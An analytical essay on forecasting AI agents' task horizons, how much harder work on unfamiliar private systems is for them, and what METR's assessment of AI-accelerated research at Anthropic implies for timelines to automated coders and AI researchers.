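A longer horizon may also save the insider less time than it seems to. In the January note for METR, Kwa points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs help half as often, each failure will probably be more complex and take a person longer to resolve.

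There is some evidence that speed on small pieces of work doesn't fully carry over to whole products. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that developers using AI coding tools had smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits, the changes that developers save as they go. Steps that need an insider could cause this, but so could slow reviews, poor coordination or a lack of demand for more software.

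### METR's forecast and Newman's additions

In its 2025 paper, METR extended its trend to tasks that take a person a month and concluded that agents could automate many such software tasks within five years. In the January note, Kwa gives the date as 2030 and thinks the forecast has held up well. If anything, it was too cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and doubling every seven months would have given eight hours by November 2026. METR reported about 40 hours, although most of the human completion times in its new task suite are estimates.

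The month in this forecast is how long the work would take a newcomer. If the familiarity factor is 10, an insider would need about two days. Kwa also warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most jobs that take people months involve working with others. None of METR's tasks had the agent consult a person, so an employer could not tell from a three-year horizon whether the agent could do a three-year project unsupervised or only with a manager's usual feedback.

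Soon after METR's paper appeared in 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, tried to adjust its extrapolation for what it leaves out. METR's trend reached month-long tasks at 50% success in about 2029. Requiring 80% success makes the horizon five times shorter, and Newman allowed another factor of 10 for lack of context, a figure from the middle of METR's measured range. The combined factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which adds about 40 months at seven months per doubling. Newman then added several years for messier tasks and work outside software, and estimated that AI fully at human level was ten or more years away.

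Newman nearly concluded that human-level AI within five years was almost impossible, but OpenAI's o3 had just scored above the trend line in its first results. Newman noted that agents could reach month-long tasks by 2027 at the faster pace those results suggested. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the same 50-fold increase takes only 20 months.

Adding up stages like this is useful because readers can replace any number they disagree with. But Newman's penalty for missing context comes from tasks that took the maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. If newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time, a penalty of 10 is much too high for a month's work. Newman also mentions that the penalty may already include some of the allowance for messiness, in which case that part would be counted twice.

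In a comment on the o3 results, Kwa guessed instead that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that AI companies can use for training, and every seven months on more realistic work. The first part fits METR's latest figure well. If the second part is also right, the gap between benchmark tasks and realistic ones doubles about every seven and a half months. The delay would then keep growing, and any fixed correction to the forecast would soon be out of date.

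Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating whose time they mean. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will fail, but that by early 2027 agents will succeed more often than not on tasks that would take a skilled engineer at the AI company a full working day. It specifies that this engineer doesn't have much context on the particular task, though they would know the company's tools.

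### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest horizon measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That rate implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra added a few hours in case the faster recent trend was real.

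By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out. With ten months left, Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

METR's November result of about 40 hours falls between the two forecasts. It matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is less than half the March guess. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra was forecasting for METR's older kind of task and the November suite is more open-ended. Still, the two errors give a good idea of how uncertain such forecasts are. One new model and a change of pace moved an informed forecaster's estimate by a factor of four within two months, more than most reasonable disagreements about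 familiarity would.

Cotra made the higher guess partly because agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons above 100 hours on such precisely specified work. Writing a compiler for a public programming language takes little inside knowledge, because the language standard defines what the compiler should do. Lack of familiarity would hold agents back far more on a system whose requirements nobody wrote down.

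### Can many agents divide a long project?

Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are collections of shorter jobs. If so, a horizon of a few weeks may not limit the size of project that agents can handle. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be an exception. An eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game is also hard to divide, because its parts affect each other.

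Manager agents would divide a large project into parts, worker agents would each complete one, and all of them would keep records thorough enough that no agent had to know the whole project. Agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could write far more documentation than human teams do. Cotra thinks this approach might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, although even well-organised human teams benefit from people with an intuitive sense of the whole.

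Dividing the work reduces *L* in the formula. A company could start as soon as agents can split the project and do the longest part that can't be split further, rather than waiting for a horizon of 167 or 1,670 hours. The familiarity factor still applies to each part. If every worker has to learn the same system from scratch, dividing a project may increase the total work, though agents can copy notes to each other much faster than people can.

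The argument is weakest where a project depends on what one person knows. Dividing the work among agents helps if the missing information is somewhere they can look. Fifty agents could each read one part of a million-line program, or each test one suspected cause of a fault, and compare results. This approach would have suited the old Matplotlib bug, which had dozens of places to check.

If a fact exists only in one engineer's memory, all fifty agents lack it and may well make the same wrong assumption. They could ask the engineer, but ten minutes a day for each agent would take more than eight hours of the engineer's day. Writing down every answer for the other agents would cut that time sharply, if the engineer can put the answers into words.

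People often can't state their tacit knowledge but can still recognise a mistake. Malo and colleagues mention a physicist who supervised a coding agent and noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although the numerical tests had passed. An insider can review agents' work without explaining the rule behind a rejection, and the agents might infer the rule after enough rejections. But the insider can't reject work until the agents have produced it, so each round adds a wait that using more agents can't shorten.

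Naur's compiler project is a reasonable guide to how agents would fare on similar work. Newcomers to the project had good documentation but still needed the original group to catch their design mistakes. Agents could probably divide most of the work on such a project among themselves, while the important decisions waited for one or two insiders. If the insiders have left, agents can run experiments to find out how the system behaves, but experiments on the code won't reveal why a customer needed a special exception ten years ago.

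### Growth faster than exponential

The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, drops this assumption in its model. The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

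Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 6.7 doublings needed for an insider's month with *c* = 10 would then take about 18 months, compared with 24 under steady growth. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 36 months. The familiarity factor of 10 adds seven months in this case, rather than the 12 it adds under steady growth, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes less time. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, the 6.7 doublings would take 32 months.

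Kwa sees a good argument that growth must eventually speed up, since an AI that could do anything a person can would handle tasks of any length and so have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how much faster each doubling comes than the last. Kwa reports that changing this setting in the Project's model moves the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. No plausible value of the familiarity factor shifts the forecast that much.

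The evidence for acceleration so far doesn't settle whether doublings will keep getting shorter. Epoch AI fitted straight-line and faster-growing curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise the growth rate once without making every later doubling shorter.

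Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of companies' computing spending. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still equals about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead relied less on the time horizon in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

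They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In a simple version, Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2 in August, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Forecasts based on the time horizon and company revenue gave similar dates.

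Engineers at an AI company work on systems they know, so their speed-up from AI already reflects any disadvantage the agents have from being less familiar with those systems. A forecaster who uses uplift therefore doesn't have to guess *c*, an advantage the AI Futures Project doesn't mention. However, the figures come partly from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was a compromise between the surveys and more sceptical estimates.

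Revenue also partly reflects work on private systems, because companies pay for agents that help with their own code. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But revenue depends on prices and available computing power as well as ability, so it can't show how much of the familiarity problem agents have overcome.

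### Faster research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR provided evidence from outside the benchmarks. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

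The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to more complex work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

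METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers' own speed must be larger than the effect on overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.

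Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and takes ever more labour to sustain. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, and far above the twofold minimum that Kwa calculated in July from the company's code output. Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment and considers much higher or lower values plausible. The squaring makes the estimate especially sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. If they were improving only 1.4 times as fast, labour would only need to double.

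The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance that it would not arrive before 2029.

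| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
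| Extrapolation of the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because most of their inputs come from one company. Even the most aggressive version of the Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that these would overturn the main conclusions.

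### What Anthropic's speed-up implies about familiarity

The scores come from well-specified tasks, but the research that raises them requires a lot of context. Anthropic's researchers know their own code, their past experiments and the reasons behind them, while agents start out knowing much less. If unfamiliarity made agents useless to insiders, as it nearly did for some developers in METR's 2025 trial, AI could hardly have sped up this research so much. So unfamiliarity probably doesn't stop agents from being useful to insiders, at least in a company that has strong reasons to prepare its systems for agents and employs people who use them all day.

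Agents may still need insiders to work with them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. This is consistent with people supplying the missing knowledge and agents doing the rest. A small firm with one busy maintainer and no written records might gain much less from the same agents.

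Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. A shortage of insiders' time would be one bottleneck. But Anthropic had METR remove the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR considered this shortage or how it ruled the shortage out.

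Anthropic redacted much more than the material on bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The material it saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and internal forecasts, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

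METR's access led it to disagree with Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR took no payment for the assessment, but acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

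The most important missing detail for a forecast is how the agents made up for the knowledge they lacked. Researchers may have typed it into their instructions, agents may have read it in the company's records, or the agents may mostly have done work that needed little of it. If agents learned from records, the familiarity factor is already shrinking, and other companies with good records could expect the same. If researchers supplied the knowledge, the factor may not have changed, and the speed-up would depend on how many insiders a company has and how much of their day they can spend explaining. METR published no breakdown of the speed-up by stage of model training, so a forecaster can't determine from its assessment which of these to assume.
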